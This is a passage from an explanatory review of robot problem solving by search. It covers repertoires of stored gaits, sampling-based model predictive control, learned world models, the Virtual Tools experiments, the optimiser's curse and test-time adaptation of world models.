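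The agent, Naive Adapt, normally shoots straight at the pigs. Once someone tells it that the game has changed, it tries combinations of a target object, a trajectory and a delay, and records each one. When a combination works, the agent keeps using it until it stops working, then resumes the search.

The table compares it with two learning agents, two agents that follow hand-written rules, and people. DQN Online keeps retraining its network after the change, while Relational Adapt has an extra component for adapting to novelty. Each figure is the percentage of levels solved in the second half of the changed levels, and the last row is the mean of the eight rows above it.

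| Change | People | Relational Adapt | DQN Online | Naive Adapt | Eagle's Wing (rules) | Pig Shooter (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a new colour | 95 | 80 | 66 | 61 | 40 | 2 |
| Fan blowing sideways | 85 | 67 | 21 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Stronger updraught | 78 | 63 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Magnetic objects | 69 | 72 | 24 | 33 | 30 | 3 |
| Slingshot on the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
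| Gravity upside down | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Updraught turned downwards | 78 | 54 | 9 | 29 | 9 | 1 |
| Storm after the first bird | 76 | 20 | 21 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Mean | 84 | 44 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 1 |

Naive Adapt is Pig Shooter with a search added, so the search raised the mean from 1% to 18%. This is about as good as a network that retrains, but far behind Relational Adapt. Gamage and colleagues explain that Naive Adapt looks for a single combination, while the objects move from level to level and different levels may need different shots. Naive Adapt records which combination worked but has no way to predict when it will work again.

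The two rows of zeros have another cause, which is the ready-made planner that Naive Adapt and Relational Adapt both use to aim their shots. This planner is built for normal gravity and a slingshot on the left. When gravity is upside down, every trajectory it produces is wrong, so searching among them is futile. An agent that released the bird at random points solved 3% of these levels because it did not use the planner.

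People had only four changed levels per combination, compared with 40 for the agents, and the human figures come from the last two of those four. The 47 players were not experienced at the game, but as with the city dweller in wild country, it is unclear how much of their performance came from search and how much from everyday experience. The learning agents date from 2023, so the gap may be smaller for current systems.

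### Making new actions out of old ones

An agent whose store lacks the right action can sometimes make it from actions it already has. In *Creative Problem Solving by Robots Using Action Primitive Discovery*, Gizzi, Guaman Castro and Sinapov gave a simulated two-armed robot a task modelled on the puzzle boxes researchers use to test animals. A wall stands between the robot and a block, and drops only while the robot holds down a button. The robot already has an action for pressing a button, but that action ends by releasing it.

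When its plan to grab the block fails, the robot tries its known actions on the objects around it and records the path of its gripper. It then cuts the path wherever the type of movement changes, performs each piece separately, and keeps the pieces that have an effect. In one example, the robot cut a button press into eight pieces. Only one had an effect, which was to push the button down and leave it there. The robot then held the button with one arm and took the block with the other.

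All 38 trials succeeded, though the robot could make as many attempts as it needed. The task was also favourable because the missing action was part of one the robot already knew, whereas a twist, for example, could not be obtained by dividing up a push.

The idea comes partly from research on animals. Gizzi and colleagues cite studies, including work on great apes and birds, which found that motor diversity, the variety of movements an animal uses, strongly predicts problem solving in several species. This fits the idea that a varied store makes a search more likely to succeed, but the variety may not be the cause, because an animal that tries many movements may also be more persistent or less afraid of the test box.

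### When nothing in the store works

Even an exhaustive search of a store covers only the behaviours in it. Cully and colleagues note that their method must stop eventually, because the robot would at worst test every gait in the map. At eight seconds each, 13,000 gaits would take about 29 hours. If none worked, the robot would have learned only that its map was inadequate, and a good gait might still exist among the 10⁴⁷ others.

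In practice, the robot stops after at most 20 trials and keeps the fastest gait it has tried, even if that gait is slow. A robot with a definite target can at least detect that it has failed. Cully and colleagues also tested an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin, with 15 runs for each of 14 kinds of damage. The arm reached the bin in every run for 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. The researchers explain that the movements needed in these two cases lay outside the map. The map sorted movements only by the gripper's final position, so it kept just one way of reaching each place.

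A robot could instead try its stored behaviours first and then switch to a complete search of the kind Baranski and Tani describe. With N stored behaviours, this delays the complete search by at most N trials and preserves its guarantee, provided that none of the behaviours does permanent harm.

### Who pays for the preparation

Cully and colleagues' robot ran eight trials after it was damaged, but each map had already taken 40 million simulated runs to build. At five seconds each, these runs amount to more than six years of walking. The comparison below separates this earlier experience from the trials after the damage, and includes a system without a store, from *Nine Trials to Recover* by Zhang (2026).

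| Source | Store | Experience beforehand | Trials after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cully and colleagues | About 13,000 gaits | 40 million simulated runs | 8 (median) |
| Grillotti and colleagues | 4,096 skills | 5 hours on the real robot, plus practice in a world model | Up to 8 in one reported case |
| Kim | 24 gaits | 1,944 simulated runs, about 6.5 hours in all | Up to 10 |
| Zhang | None | A gait for the undamaged body | 9 |

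Zhang simulated soft robots with a fifth of their actuators stuck, and used Bayesian optimisation to adjust the timing of the others. Nine trials improved the walking of 69 of 75 bodies, even in the worse of two kinds of damage for each body. This shows that a prepared store is not always necessary. However, the search started from a gait designed for the same body, and each trial began with a reset. The robot could keep its old gait if the search found nothing better, so its score could not fall.

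Whether a store is worth preparing depends on how often it will be useful. Every robot of the same design can use Cully and colleagues' map, for many different injuries, which justifies two weeks of computing. A store of ways to move one particular roll of carpet would be a waste unless it also helped with other obstacles. A store can be worth preparing even for rare problems if enough of them share solutions.

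The preparation also takes expert time, because for each new skill someone usually has to define what counts as success, how to score an attempt and which differences between attempts matter, often by trial and error. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) had a language model write all three from a plain-language description of the task. On four simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, this produced better stores than rules written by experts. Garrabé and colleagues expect that the experts' rules would produce more variety in longer runs.

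## Searching in a model before acting

Cully and colleagues' walking robot relied on candidates that a simulator had produced before the damage. A robot that can simulate fast enough can keep using the simulator to generate new candidates for the problem it faces. In the corridor, it could simulate a hundred ways of pushing the roll of carpet before touching it.

### A loop of short plans

The usual way to do this on a robot is *model predictive control*. The robot repeats the following steps, often many times a second:

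1. It estimates its present state.
2. It proposes several sequences of actions, each covering a short period ahead called the *horizon*, often about a second.
3. It simulates each sequence from its present state. One such simulated run is a *rollout*.
4. It gives each rollout a cost, such as the distance still left to the goal plus a penalty for falling over.
5. It carries out the first action of the cheapest sequence and starts again.

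Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, trace the idea to the late 1960s and list uses from chemical plants to humanoid robots.

Because the robot plans again after every action, it never follows a prediction for long. Each round of planning can also be rough. Howell and colleagues compare the process to surfing rather than mountain climbing, because the world keeps changing while the planner computes. It is better to improve the plan a little and measure again than to perfect a plan for a state that has already passed. Each round starts from the previous plan, so the improvements accumulate.

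The main weakness of this loop is that it plans only a short way ahead. If the robot must back away from the goal for five seconds to get round an obstacle, but plans only one second ahead, it will predict only that backing away worsens the plan's score. Unlike a complete search, the loop is therefore not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists, and the robot may keep choosing the same reasonable-looking plan forever.

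### One round with three candidates

Predictive sampling is the simplest version of the loop. The planner makes copies of its current plan with random noise added, simulates the original and the copies, and adopts whichever scores best.

Suppose the hospital robot is driving towards the gap beside the carpet and has to shift 0.9 m to the right to line up with it. A plan lists how far it shifts in each of the next two seconds, and the cost is the error that remains afterwards. With invented numbers, a round of three candidates might look like this:

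| Candidate | Noise added (m) | Plan (m) | Predicted shift (m) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | none | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Copy A | +0.1, −0.2 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Copy B | +0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The robot adopts copy B and tries to shift 0.5 m in the first second. Suppose a wheel slips and the robot shifts only 0.4 m. The next round starts from the robot's actual position and looks for a plan to cover the remaining 0.5 m, so the robot doesn't need to detect that a wheel slipped.

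Real plans contain many more numbers. Howell and colleagues simulated a humanoid with 21 controls, so a plan of 100 time steps would contain 2,100 numbers. Their planner chooses values for only a few moments and joins them with a curve. With five moments, it would choose only 105 numbers. According to *Sampling Strategy Design for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), an earlier team used the same method to run this kind of planner in real time on legged robots.

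The humanoid got up from the floor, and a simulated hand turned a cube to a requested orientation. Each plan update took 1 to 20 milliseconds on a single processor. Howell and colleagues intended predictive sampling only as a baseline. They say they introduced it because it is not good, and they were surprised that it competed with more elaborate methods. All of these tests were in simulation.

### Averaging instead of choosing

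Two other common algorithms combine candidates instead of picking one. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) averages the best few, called elites, to get its next plan, and usually sets the amount of noise according to how much the elites differ. In the example, averaging the best two candidates gives the plan (0.4, 0.3), with a predicted error of 0.2 m.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) averages all the candidates, giving each a weight proportional to

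exp(−S/λ),

where S is the candidate's cost and λ is a number called the temperature. With λ = 0.1, the current plan gets a weight of about 11%, copy A 4% and copy B 84%. The average is roughly (0.47, 0.29), with an error of 0.14 m. As λ approaches zero, the best candidate gets all the weight and MPPI becomes predictive sampling. (Howell and colleagues call this case "infinite temperature", presumably because they define temperature the other way round.)

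Both averages are worse than copy B here. With many candidates, though, averaging cancels much of the random noise and tends to give smoother movements. But averaging can fail badly when there are two different ways to succeed. If one good candidate passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average hits the pillar.

In *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) tested how easily these algorithms get stuck. A simulated point had to escape a U-shaped trap to reach a goal. The planner ran 25 times a second, each time trying 128 candidates over the next 0.72 seconds. MPPI and CEM never escaped in six runs each, and predictive sampling escaped once. MPPI settled near the middle of the trap, where the pull of the goal balanced the penalty for touching walls, while CEM kept circling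 near the inner wall.

A fourth algorithm, Model Tensor Planning (MTP), escaped in all six runs. It tries candidates from across the whole range of possible controls, as well as noisy copies of the current plan. This lets the planner try something totally different, as Baranski and Tani think an agent should after a failure. However, MTP still compares candidates by their cost within the horizon and doesn't record what has already failed.

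### Results on real robots

Dierking and colleagues also used the four algorithms to control a real robot arm that had to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner simulated 1,024 candidates eight to ten times a second on a graphics card. MTP got the block closest to the target on average over six slightly different starting positions. MPPI often did not touch the block. Predictive sampling made contact aggressively and overshot, and CEM moved smoothly but stalled after a first correction.

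Simulating the physics took up most of the computing time. With time steps longer than 0.025 seconds, simulated objects sank into each other and then flew apart unrealistically. Shorter steps fixed this but left only enough time to simulate a short way ahead. A robot that pushes things therefore has to trade how accurately it simulates contact against how far ahead it looks, at least until computers get faster.

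Legged robots can replan more often. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes an experiment in which MPPI controlled a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, at 100 Hz. The robot got over a box nearly as tall as itself by hopping, repositioning its feet or briefly leaning on its body. MPPI needed no prior training.

In *Sumo*, Zhang, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to handle heavier objects. A policy trained beforehand by reinforcement learning keeps the robot balanced and turns commands into joint movements, while a CEM planner above it searches for good commands. In its basic form, the planner chooses only nine numbers at a time, three for the body's velocity and six for the arm. It simulates 32 candidates 1.5 seconds ahead, averages the best three, and repeats this 20 times a second. Simulating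 the 32 candidates took about 43 milliseconds on a desktop processor, just within the 50 available.

| Task on the real robot | Successes in 10 trials | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Stand a tyre upright | 10 | 9 |
| Stand a crowd barrier upright | 9 | 11 |
| Stand a traffic cone upright | 9 | 10 |
| Stand a chair upright | 8 | 27 |
| Stack one tyre on another | 8 | 17 |
| Drag a crowd barrier | 9 | 20 |
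| Drag a tyre rack | 9 | 19 |
| Push a heavy box | 10 | 38 |

Of the 80 trials, 72 succeeded. The tyre weighs 15 kg and Spot's arm can lift at most 11 kg, so the robot also had to use its legs and body.

In simulated tests, the planner succeeded in at most half of the trials on each of five objects when it had to choose joint movements directly. With the trained policy underneath, it succeeded in at least 80% of trials on each. The policy makes the search easier by leaving the planner fewer numbers to choose and by keeping most candidates from ending in a fall.

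Zhang and colleagues also replaced the planner with a second trained policy, which gave commands to the same lower level. They trained it to push a box, varying the box's size, weight and friction. It succeeded every time with the box but did much worse with objects such as a tyre or a traffic cone. The planner handled the new objects without retraining once the researchers swapped the object's model in the simulator. Changing the cost function also let them switch the task from moving an object to standing it upright.

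Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gave the planner an advantage. Its simulator contained the new object's shape and weight, whereas the policy received only the object's position and velocity. A policy that also received the shape and weight might have coped better. Still, one strength of planning is that new information about an object can be added directly to the model, without any practice.

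In the real tests, engineers had modelled every object in advance, cameras around the room tracked the objects' positions, and each task had its own cost function, sometimes with marked places to grip. For a one-off problem, such as a roll of carpet in a hospital corridor, somebody has to supply all of this information on the spot.

A robot can build its own simple model. Lafratta, Porr and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-loop multi-step planning with innate physics knowledge*, gave a small wheeled robot a laser scanner and a two-dimensional physics engine. The robot turned its scans into simulated obstacles and simulated chains of simple behaviours, such as turning left and driving straight. Its target was a metre ahead, behind an obstacle. It found a plan in all ten runs, in an average of 0.064 seconds, after simulating about 33 states. It brushed the obstacle twice while carrying out its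 plans. A simpler controller that only reacted to what was in front of it never reached the target.

A longer account, *Closed-loop Multi-step Planning* (Lafratta, Porr and colleagues, 2024), argues that an agent with a built-in grasp of physics can predict an action's outcome without performing it, and so may not need trial and error to plan. The experiment supports this for driving around obstacles. But the agent's model treats objects as rectangles to avoid, and a laser scan doesn't show whether a carpet will roll when pushed.

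### Learning a model or learning a policy

If nobody can write a model, the robot can learn one from recordings of earlier movements. It could also use the same recordings to train a policy. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared these two uses in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, using 23 datasets that contained no rewards. The agent was a simulated point that had to reach a goal.

The planning method PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model) trains two networks. An encoder turns an image of the scene into a list of numbers, z. A predictor takes z and an action and predicts the list for the next image. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the one the encoder produces from that image. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same list, so the training objective includes extra terms to prevent this.

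To reach a goal, PLDM encodes an image of the goal as z_goal and uses MPPI to look for actions that minimise

‖z_goal − ẑ₁‖ + ‖z_goal − ẑ₂‖ + … + ‖z_goal − ẑ_H‖,

where ẑ₁ to ẑ_H are the predictions for the next H steps. The sum is small if the point gets close to the goal early and stays there.

The other five methods are *model-free*, meaning they train a policy and don't plan with a model. GCBC imitates recorded movements towards a goal. GCIQL and HIQL learn how valuable each state is for reaching a goal, and HIQL also chooses intermediate goals. CRL learns which goals the agent is likely to reach from each state. HILP learns to represent states so that the distance between two states matches the number of steps from one to the other. It then trains a policy to move in any chosen direction within this representation.

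The first set of tests used two rooms with a door between them, in an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The agent started in one room and had 200 steps to reach a goal in the other. About 35% of the recorded paths in one dataset went through the door, while none did in another dataset of the same size.

| Method | Good data (% success) | No recorded path through the door (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
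| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |

Planning came last when there was plenty of good data. Sobal and colleagues suspect that PLDM benefits less from good paths because it learns how the point moves rather than where a good path goes. That seems plausible, since planning each journey afresh gains little when recordings already cover nearly every journey the agent will have to make.

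In the second column, PLDM came second but failed in about two thirds of trials. The missing door crossings cannot fully explain this, because HILP succeeded every time with the same data. Sobal and colleagues attribute HILP's success to the structure of its representation, which makes it easy to connect separate paths. Learning a model is therefore not the only way to combine old experience in new ways, and it was not the best way on this test.

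PLDM outperformed all the model-free methods when there was little data. With only a few thousand recorded steps, instead of the usual three million, it still succeeded in almost half the trials. HILP needed the most data before it did well.

PLDM and HILP also performed best when the recordings were poor. Crossing from one corner of the scene to another could take about 90 steps, but some datasets contained only paths of 16 steps. In others, the agent had moved at random and mostly stayed near its starting point. The other four methods learn to reach goals that appear later in the same recorded path, so these datasets gave them few examples of distant goals. A model of single steps can be trained on short paths because the planner can chain the steps together.

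Finally, Sobal and colleagues reversed the task, so the agent had to escape from a pursuer. For PLDM, this only required changing the sign of the cost. HILP could reverse its direction of travel in a similar way, but PLDM escaped more often. The other four methods can only approach a goal, so the researchers left them out.

### Mazes unlike the training mazes

The test closest to a one-off problem used mazes that the agent had never entered. Each maze is a 4-by-4 grid of cells that are either open or walls. The agent sees the maze from above and controls its own acceleration, so it has to deal with momentum. Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, always with a million recorded steps of random movement in total, and then tested the methods on 40 new mazes.

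PLDM did best, even with only five training mazes. To see how unfamiliarity affected the methods, the researchers also grouped new mazes by their distance from the training mazes, measured as the smallest number of cells that would have to change to turn a new maze into a training maze. For example, a maze that needs one open cell blocked and one wall opened has a distance of two. They tested five mazes at each distance, with five trials in each. As the distance grew, every model-free method succeeded less often, while PLDM still reached its goals reliably.

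When the researchers trained and tested the methods in a single fixed maze, all six succeeded in 97 to 100% of trials. The model-free methods could therefore learn to get through a maze, but they did not generalise well to other layouts.

Here, learning how things move transferred better than learning what to do. A wall stops the agent in every maze, but the best direction from the top left corner depends on where the walls are. PLDM learns how walls affect movement, then searches for the best direction in each maze.

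However, PLDM's advantage in the mazes may come partly from its network design rather than from planning. Its networks process the image in small overlapping patches and preserve the image's layout, which suits a world where the agent's next move depends only on the cells around it. The model-free methods used published implementations with their own network designs. Giving the best of them a similar network would show how much of the advantage comes from planning.

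The advantage also requires more computing time. In the two rooms, PLDM took 13.4 seconds for a 200-step episode, or about 67 milliseconds per step, while GCIQL took 0.12 seconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds per step.

### What a moving point leaves out

Tasks in which a point moves through a maze are well suited to separating the effects of data, goals and layouts. Researchers can generate millions of steps with little compute, change one wall at a time and measure exactly how much a new layout differs from the old ones. These experiments give fairly strong evidence that a learned model can help an agent apply experience from a few layouts to others.

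They are much less informative about moving a roll of carpet. The image of a maze shows everything that determines whether a path works except the agent's velocity, which the agent also receives. An image of a carpet doesn't show its weight or whether something behind it will stop it from rolling. A bad push can also jam the roll, whereas the point moving through the maze changes nothing when it hits a wall. The maze agent also receives its goal as an image of a state it can reach, but many practical problems come without a picture of the solution.

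The physics is also simpler in a maze, where walls affect the point one at a time and always in the same way. A gripper, a carpet and a floor push on each other, and a slight change in where they touch can send the carpet in another direction. A maze has none of the contact problems in Dierking and colleagues' robot experiment. Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings will carry over to physical robots, though they expect the effects of data quality to hold.

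Unlike ARMS, PLDM also saw the whole maze from above and had a million steps of experience from similar mazes. Its success shows that search in a model can work when the agent has relevant experience and a clear view, so it does not support Baranski and Tani's stronger claim that an agent can succeed without them.

### People with unfamiliar tools

Someone who needs to drive in a tent peg without a hammer will probably look for a rock, and if the first one doesn't work, try a different grip or a heavier rock. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum built a computer game called Virtual Tools to study this kind of improvisation (*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, 2019).

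Each level shows a two-dimensional scene with a red object and a green target area. The player picks one of three oddly shaped tools and places it somewhere in the scene. Objects then move under gravity, and the player can't intervene. Depending on the level, the tool may have to launch the red object, block it or hold up a platform for it to roll across. If the object misses the target, the player can reset the scene and try again.

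In the main experiment, 94 people each played 14 of 20 levels and could give up on a level after two minutes. On average, they solved 81% of levels and made 4.5 attempts per level. Everyone solved the easiest level, but only 31% solved the hardest. Some players had the right idea immediately and only had to adjust the tool's position. Others started with an idea that could not work. One tried to build a bridge for a ball that would not roll, and needed several attempts to discover that the tool could hook round a ledge and launch the ball.

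Allen and colleagues suggest that people guess, imagine the result and learn from it. Their computer model of this process, "Sample, Simulate, Update" (SSUP), works as follows:

1. It picks an object that can move and considers placing a tool above or below it.
2. It simulates this placement four times in a physics engine, with random errors in how objects collide.
3. It scores the placement by how much closer the red object gets to the target than it would without a tool. If the average score is high enough, the model tries the placement in the game. If five proposals have failed to reach this level, it tries the best one so far.
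4. After each simulation or real attempt, it shifts its future proposals towards placements that scored well. Now and then it goes back to its original way of guessing, in case it is stuck on a bad idea.

Suppose the ball would get no closer than 200 pixels to the target without a tool. In four simulations with a tool, it gets within 20, 40, 60 and 80 pixels, an average of 50. The score is then

1 − 50/200 = 0.75.

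SSUP needed an average of 4.24 attempts per level, close to the human figure. It also tended to do poorly on the same levels as people. Across levels, its success rates correlated with theirs at 0.86, and its numbers of attempts at 0.71.

The researchers then removed each part of the model in turn. Without its initial guesses about objects, SSUP searched in the wrong places. Without simulation, it tried placements that had no chance of working, and without updating, it did not concentrate on promising ones. All three reduced versions matched people less well and typically needed more attempts.

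They also trained a network by reinforcement learning on 4,500 randomly generated levels to propose placements directly. During the test, it updated its proposals as SSUP did. It needed the most attempts of all these models, and its success rate was barely above that of random guessing. Again, practice at choosing actions transferred poorly, while a general model of physics was useful on every level. But the training method dates from 2015, and the general AI models that now operate robot arms might do far better.

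In a second experiment, 50 other people played ten new levels, some of which required new strategies such as balancing or breaking things. Without any adjustment, SSUP matched people's success rates even more closely, with a correlation of 0.95. Removing the guesses or the simulation again made it worse. Removing the updating had no reliable effect, so the evidence for updating is weaker.

People and SSUP sometimes found different solutions. On a level where a ball had to come out of a container, SSUP quickly found that placing a tool underneath would tip the container. Many people tried to tip it from above, which was harder. People are better than SSUP at noticing a tool that exactly fits a hole, and they can work backwards from the goal. Allen and colleagues designed two levels to illustrate these weaknesses in SSUP, which solved the levels only 10% and 8% of the time.

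### How much of human problem solving is search?

The Virtual Tools results partly support Baranski and Tani's picture of a city dweller who gets through wild country by searching. People usually failed a few times before they succeeded, and many changed their approach after a failure. They generally did not know the answer in advance, so search plays a part in how people solve these problems.

However, the search was very narrow. A player who placed tools at random would solve few levels, and SSUP could match people only because the researchers supplied it with sensible guesses and a physics engine. People must have got their equivalents from evolution or from years of watching things fall, roll and tip over. Allen and colleagues also tested a version of the model that learned the weight, friction and bounciness of objects during play. It described people no better than a version that didn't,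 so the players seem to have already known most of the physics they needed.

In CBMM's *How humans use objects in novel ways to solve problems*, a news article from the research centre behind the study, Tenenbaum contrasts the handful of trials that people need with the millions that reinforcement learning requires. The contrast is fair for a single level of the game, but it leaves out everything that happened before the first trial, just as counting only the eight gaits the robot tried would leave out the millions it had simulated. The experiment suggests that living beings search quickly because their knowledge transfers to new problems. The premise that they solve such problems mainly by search is therefore misleading if it implies that they could do so just as well without transferable knowledge.

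The evidence about how people think during the game is indirect, because a model can need the same number of attempts as a person for different reasons. No model in the study predicted people's individual placements as well as it could have. Failure also has milder consequences in the game than in most physical problems, because the game resets each time and nothing breaks.

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), participants could play on a practice board before judging the likely payoff of unfamiliar board games. They made an average of only 1.6 practice runs, though the researchers point out that they may have simulated much more in their heads.

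Some animals appear to rely more on search by acting. *Innovative problem solving in macaws* describes an earlier experiment in which capuchin monkeys had to push a reward out of an apparatus by inserting one short stick behind another. Three monkeys succeeded, but only after repeatedly inserting sticks from both sides. This suggests that they did not picture the finished tool and just kept inserting sticks until the reward came within reach. Two sticks from the same side were enough, so trying without a plan took little effort. The macaw researchers made their task harder to solve this way by requiring at least four small stones from one side.

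*Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* found that the harder a task was, the more times an animal interacted with the apparatus before first solving it. Trial and error would produce this pattern, but so would thinking longer about harder tasks while handling the apparatus.

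## When the model is wrong

A robot that plans in a learned model relies on that model, rather than on a policy, to cope with new problems. Like a policy, a model is usually accurate on cases that resemble its training data and less accurate elsewhere. Planning can make this weakness worse, because a planner picks the candidate with the best predicted result, and a candidate can get an excellent prediction simply because the model is wrong about it.

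### Picking the luckiest prediction

Suppose the hospital robot compares different ways of pushing the roll of carpet, and each would leave the roll 50 cm from where it needs to be. The model's predictions are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The robot picks the push predicted to leave the roll closest to its target.

| Pushes compared | Predicted distance for the chosen push, on average (cm) | Actual distance (cm) |
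|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 50 |
| 100 | 24.9 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 17.6 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 50 |

More search makes the chosen push look better without making it any better. This effect is known as the optimiser's curse. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give its approximate size as

σ√(2 ln N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N the number of candidates. For 1,000 pushes this is 37 cm, slightly more than the 32 cm in the table.

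The curse can also make the robot miss a good plan. If one push really would leave the roll only 20 cm away, the robot picks it about 90% of the time when it is mixed with ten bad pushes, but only about 41% when it is mixed with 1,000. A larger search may also find more good pushes, so whether it helps depends on how common they are and how large the model's errors are.

Real prediction errors are similar for similar pushes, so 1,000 near-copies of one push have far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of misleading the robot. But errors also tend to be largest where data are scarce, and *SAFER* (2026) points out that maximising the predicted score draws a planner towards candidates with large errors. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) notes that simulating each candidate several times reduces the random part of the error but not the bias.

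### Too little search or a bad model?

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good candidate. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, Jia and colleagues used simulated tasks with a known solution. Whenever the planner failed, they checked whether the model gave the known solution a better score than the planner's candidates. If it did, the search had missed a good candidate. Otherwise, the model's scores were wrong.

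With a world model called DINO-WM, the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures on PushT, where a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into position. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the model was at fault in all 67 failures. The rule for scoring outcomes was sound on Metaworld. It ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time when applied to what actually happened, but only 54% of the time when applied to the model's predictions, which is barely better than chance.

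A search four times as large raised the number of successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld it found plans with better predicted scores in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. (With a second world model they rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.)

Jia and colleagues also deliberately degraded the PushT model by storing its predictor's numbers in only 4 bits each. A planner that began its search from recorded demonstrations then solved 6 of 96 tasks, down from 86 with the undamaged model. The tasks, demonstrations and planner were the same, so the damage to the model must account for the drop.

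On Metaworld, ignoring the model worked better. Averaging 30 similar movements from demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among the same 30 solved at most 87. However, averaging requires demonstrations of similar tasks, which an agent with a one-off problem may not have. It also relied on knowing where the robot's hand should end up, and solved only 13 tasks without that information.

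Extra search can even undo earlier progress. In *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had DINO-WM plan a path through a door in a wall. The success rate peaked at 57.6% after 11 rounds of refining the plan and fell to 35.6% after 30, even though the model kept predicting better results. A planner therefore can't rely on its own predictions alone to decide when to stop.

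A planner can instead penalise plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues ran each prediction several times with random parts of the network switched off, and lowered a plan's score when the results differed. At the best settings this raised success by one to three points on three tasks, but a strong penalty lowered it by 13 points on a fourth.

### How errors grow along a rollout

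A rollout feeds each prediction back into the model to produce the next one, so errors accumulate. If every step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the total after H steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

With a new error of 1 cm per step, this gives:

| L | After 5 steps (cm) | After 20 steps (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
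| 1.2 | 7.4 | 187 |

L is smaller than 1 when a wall guides the roll back into line, and larger than 1 when the roll is balanced on the edge of a step, because a tiny difference then determines which way it falls.

Frequent replanning limits the growth of prediction errors, because each new rollout starts from the robot's latest measured state. Suppose the roll has to move 90 cm, and the model predicts that a full push will move it 30 cm when it actually moves it 20 cm. If the robot makes three full pushes without replanning, the roll ends up 30 cm short. If it replans after every push, the roll is about 3 cm short after five pushes.

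Replanning corrects the robot's position but not its model. If the roll has jammed against a door frame and the model doesn't account for this, the robot will make the same wrong prediction before every push and may repeat the push indefinitely unless it changes the model.

### Correcting the model during use

After every action, a robot can compare the model's prediction with what happened. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to adapt a world model while the robot is working, which is called test-time adaptation. The robot plans, carries out the first part of its plan, and makes one small change to the network to reduce its error on the last five observations. Then it plans again. The update adds at most 0.03 seconds, and the network returns to its original state before the next task.

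The method helped most when training data were scarce. A model trained on 1,000 runs with one block shape succeeded in 28.1% of tasks without adaptation and 60.8% with it. Training on sixteen times as much data raised the success rate without adaptation to only 43.5%. In mazes with new layouts, adaptation raised the success rate from 49.3% to 55.3%, or to 70.7% when the researchers updated a different layer of the predictor.

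*GOALPOST* (Zou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that adaptation shifted the model's predictions for all candidates by nearly the same amount in the same direction, so most of the gain did not come from better predictions of how different actions lead to different results.

Such a shift may seem useless, because it leaves the differences between candidates unchanged. But it does change which one lands closest to the goal. Suppose the roll should end up at the 100 cm mark, and the model places every result 10 cm too far along:

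| Push | Actual result (cm) | Original prediction (cm) | Prediction after a shift of −10 (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 110 | 100 |

With the original model, the robot chooses A, which falls short. After the shift, it chooses B. The shift has the same effect as keeping the original predictions and moving the goal to 110 cm.

Zou and colleagues tested this by separating the shift from the rest of the update. In their main test, a pusher had to move blocks of four shapes, and adaptation raised the success rate from 34.1% to 59.6%. Adding only the shift to the original model raised it to 58.0%, which is 94% of the gain. Removing the shift from the adapted model lowered its success rate to 33.5%. Random shifts of the same size did not help, and reversing the shift lowered success by 10.7 percentage points. Shifts from other attempts with the same shape recovered only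 about a third of the gain, so the right correction depends on the current situation.

In all 32 settings where adaptation clearly helped, adding the shift also helped. Removing the shift took away most of the gain in 18 settings and left a clear part of it in five. The other results were too uncertain or inconsistent to classify.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently reached much the same result in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, where the shift alone recovered 91% of the gain. When they carried a correction over from one attempt to the next, success fell by 25.7 points compared with a fresh correction, and the planner did worse than with no correction.

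Errors about how results depend on the action took much longer to correct. For an unfamiliar shape, these errors had fallen by only 1% after 10 attempts and by 18% after 100. Niu and colleagues suggest that a single attempt contains too little variety, since the agent sees the result of only one action in each state. An agent facing a one-off problem can therefore learn to correct its aim during the attempt, but this kind of adaptation teaches it little about actions it has not tried.

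### Optimistic adaptation

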